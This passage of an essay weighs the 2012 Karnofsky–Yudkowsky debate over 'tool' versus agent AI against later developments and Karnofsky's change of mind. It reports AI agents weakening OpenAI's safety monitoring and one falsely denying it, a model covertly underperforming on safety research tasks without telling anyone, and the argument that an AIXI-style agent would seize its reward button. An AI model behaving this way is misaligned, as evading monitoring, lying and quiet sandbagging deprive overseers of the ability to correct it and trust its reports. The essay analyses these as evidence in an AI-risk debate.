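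Karnofsky's own objection was about what form the machines would take. In his 2011 conversation with Tallinn, he had sketched a "tool" AGI that would work out what the user wanted, predict the outcome of every possible action, and report the highest-scoring action without carrying it out.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, answered that every line of this sketch contained an unsolved problem. No program can examine every possible action, so its answer would depend on how it searched. Reporting the answer is also hard. If a chess computer tells you to move a pawn and you ask why, the full explanation is a tree of billions of positions. A tool that chose its words for their effects could also do harm by talking. In an example from a reader, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in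 despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

They also disagreed about what developers would choose to build. Karnofsky thought that most software naturally makes suggestions to people. Yudkowsky replied that people notice the programs that ask them questions and overlook the rest, such as those that move data around in a computer's memory or change a car's fuel mix. He expected programmers to leave people out whenever the burden of getting human advice outweighed its benefit.

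Yudkowsky's forecast has held up better. Companies now use AI agents widely, and the agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Karnofsky was right about the first few years, when most people used language models to answer questions. But companies could turn the same models into agents by letting them run programs and use other software. So a safe period of tools did not guarantee that agents wouldn't follow, much as Muehlhauser had warned.

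Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. In two cases that OpenAI described that month, according to ABC News, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. We would expect cases like these under the Institute's theory, but also under the ordinary view that new software has faults, so they are only modest evidence for the theory. They are stronger evidence against the idea that a capable system will reliably stay within its instructions.

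### Goals that nobody wrote down

The Institute was less successful at predicting how people would build AI. In his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky used AIXI, a design for an ideal agent, as his example of predicting an AI's behaviour from its mathematics. AIXI's inventor agreed, after talking to the Institute, that the agent would kill its users and seize control of its reward button. On this view, safety depends on writing down the right goal.

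Developers of today's systems train a model on huge amounts of text, reward it for good answers, and then test it to find out how it behaves. They don't write down a goal in that sense, so the Institute's hope of specifying a Friendly utility function doesn't fit this method. Karnofsky's hope that people could inspect a tool's reasoning doesn't fit it either, because nobody can simply read a trained model's reasons off its billions of numbers.

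The Institute's underlying worry, that a machine might pursue something other than what its makers intended, applies even if nobody writes the goal in equations. OpenAI's November 2026 study, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, is evidence against Karnofsky's suggestion that "intelligent" and "Friendly" might turn out to be the same thing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16% of the graded items in coding tasks described as research on making AI more capable, but about 10% when the tasks were described as safety research. It did not tell anyone that it was doing worse work. The drop was linked to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would often have been right. Quietly underperforming is far from trying to take over, but a system can clearly be intelligent without being helpful.

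Karnofsky's doubts about a sudden jump look better. Companies have released a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and researchers could study real systems instead of imagined ones. This is close to the gradual development that he thought would make early theories of Friendliness useless. It doesn't rule out a later jump, and the Institute always argued that the jump would come once AI could do AI research itself.

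### How much the absence of a catastrophe shows

AI has not wiped out humanity, but how much this counts against the Institute depends on when it expected the disaster. In his 2012 summary, Karnofsky put the arrival of AGI 20 to 100 years away, a period that does not begin until 2032. Even the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, who were far more worried than the superforecasters, put the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 at only 0.02%.

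Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that AI would destroy humanity this century and, if it was going to, a 5% chance that it would do so before the end of 2026. Survival until then has a probability of 95% if the claim is true and 100% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.95, which lowers the 10% to about 9.5%. If the chance of disaster by then were 90% instead of 5%, the ratio would be 0.1, and the 10% would fall to about 1%. Survival so far is therefore strong evidence against confident predictions of an early catastrophe, but almost no evidence against the Institute's main claim. It may be even weaker evidence because, as Bostrom and Tegmark argued about particle colliders, nobody would be alive to observe the alternative.

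By the same arithmetic, continued survival will become stronger evidence against the claim over time. If the 2030s and 2040s pass with very capable AI in wide use and no disaster, people who now give the claim a high probability should lower it a good deal.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky changed his mind well before most of these developments. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of supporting work on AI risk. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, a longer document he wrote at the same time, gives his reasons.

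When he first heard the Institute's arguments in 2007, he found them interesting but felt unqualified to judge them. He was most struck that hardly anyone with relevant expertise agreed with them. He assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them. After discussing the difference between tools and agents with the Institute's supporters and with friends in technical jobs, he decided that this was probably the missing counterargument.

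In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and began meeting people who worked on AI. Many of their colleagues had no interest in the risk, or feared that discussing it would make them look unserious, but they didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the following year. Karnofsky thought it made much the same case as the Institute, only more clearly, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms convincing, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015 finally convinced him that the risk deserved serious attention.

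He concluded that no academic field was responsible for the question, so the experts' silence was not evidence either way. He had treated the lack of endorsements as a large likelihood ratio against the Institute, but experts who had never considered the subject would have been silent whether or not the Institute was right.

Progress in AI also influenced him. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, made it look easier to build an agent than a tool. Deep learning made it seem very hard to tell how a system reached its answers. In 2012 he had thought both outcomes were possible but unlikely.

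Karnofsky's attitude to strange arguments changed too. He had believed that people rarely achieve much without feedback loops, but reading history persuaded him that this was too strict. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, for example, used fairly simple reasoning to argue for equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts, all of which repelled many people at the time. Karnofsky became more willing to take seriously a simple argument that has no clear flaw, leads somewhere surprising and makes many people uncomfortable. This is almost exactly the kind of argument that Kruel and Alexander had advised people to resist. Bentham is a rather favourable example, though, because people remember the reformers whose conclusions later became popular. Karnofsky knew about this problem but thought there were too many cases like Bentham's for it to explain them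 all.

He still disagreed with some of what the Institute's supporters had said. He thought it unwise to act on an idea merely because it seemed logical, and he rejected the argument from a tiny chance of success. He also didn't think he had made a logical mistake in 2012, but wrote that new observations had changed his mind and that his new views might be as flawed as the old ones. Most of those observations were about how experts behaved, so they were stronger evidence that he had been wrong to rely on experts' silence than that AI was dangerous. They still led him to announce, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that Open Philanthropy would make the subject a major priority and place a larger bet on it that year than on any of its other causes.

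### The two sides in 2026

The Institute once argued mainly for research on a theory of Friendliness, and it now wants all work towards smarter-than-human AI to stop. AI has progressed gradually, as Karnofsky expected, but this has not reassured the Institute.

Its leading critics have also changed their position. In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, with Rishi Bommasani, published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence, and they argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The mathematical proofs are of the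 first kind, and taking over the world would be of the second. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, while the Institute recommends a halt.

Yudkowsky had said that he would set AI aside if someone could show that the risk was below 1%. Bentham's Bulldog calculated a risk of 2.6%, which is too high to meet that condition. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is low enough, but it would also have to be reliable enough to show that the risk is below 1%. They made it in 2022, when they also gave an AI only a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025.
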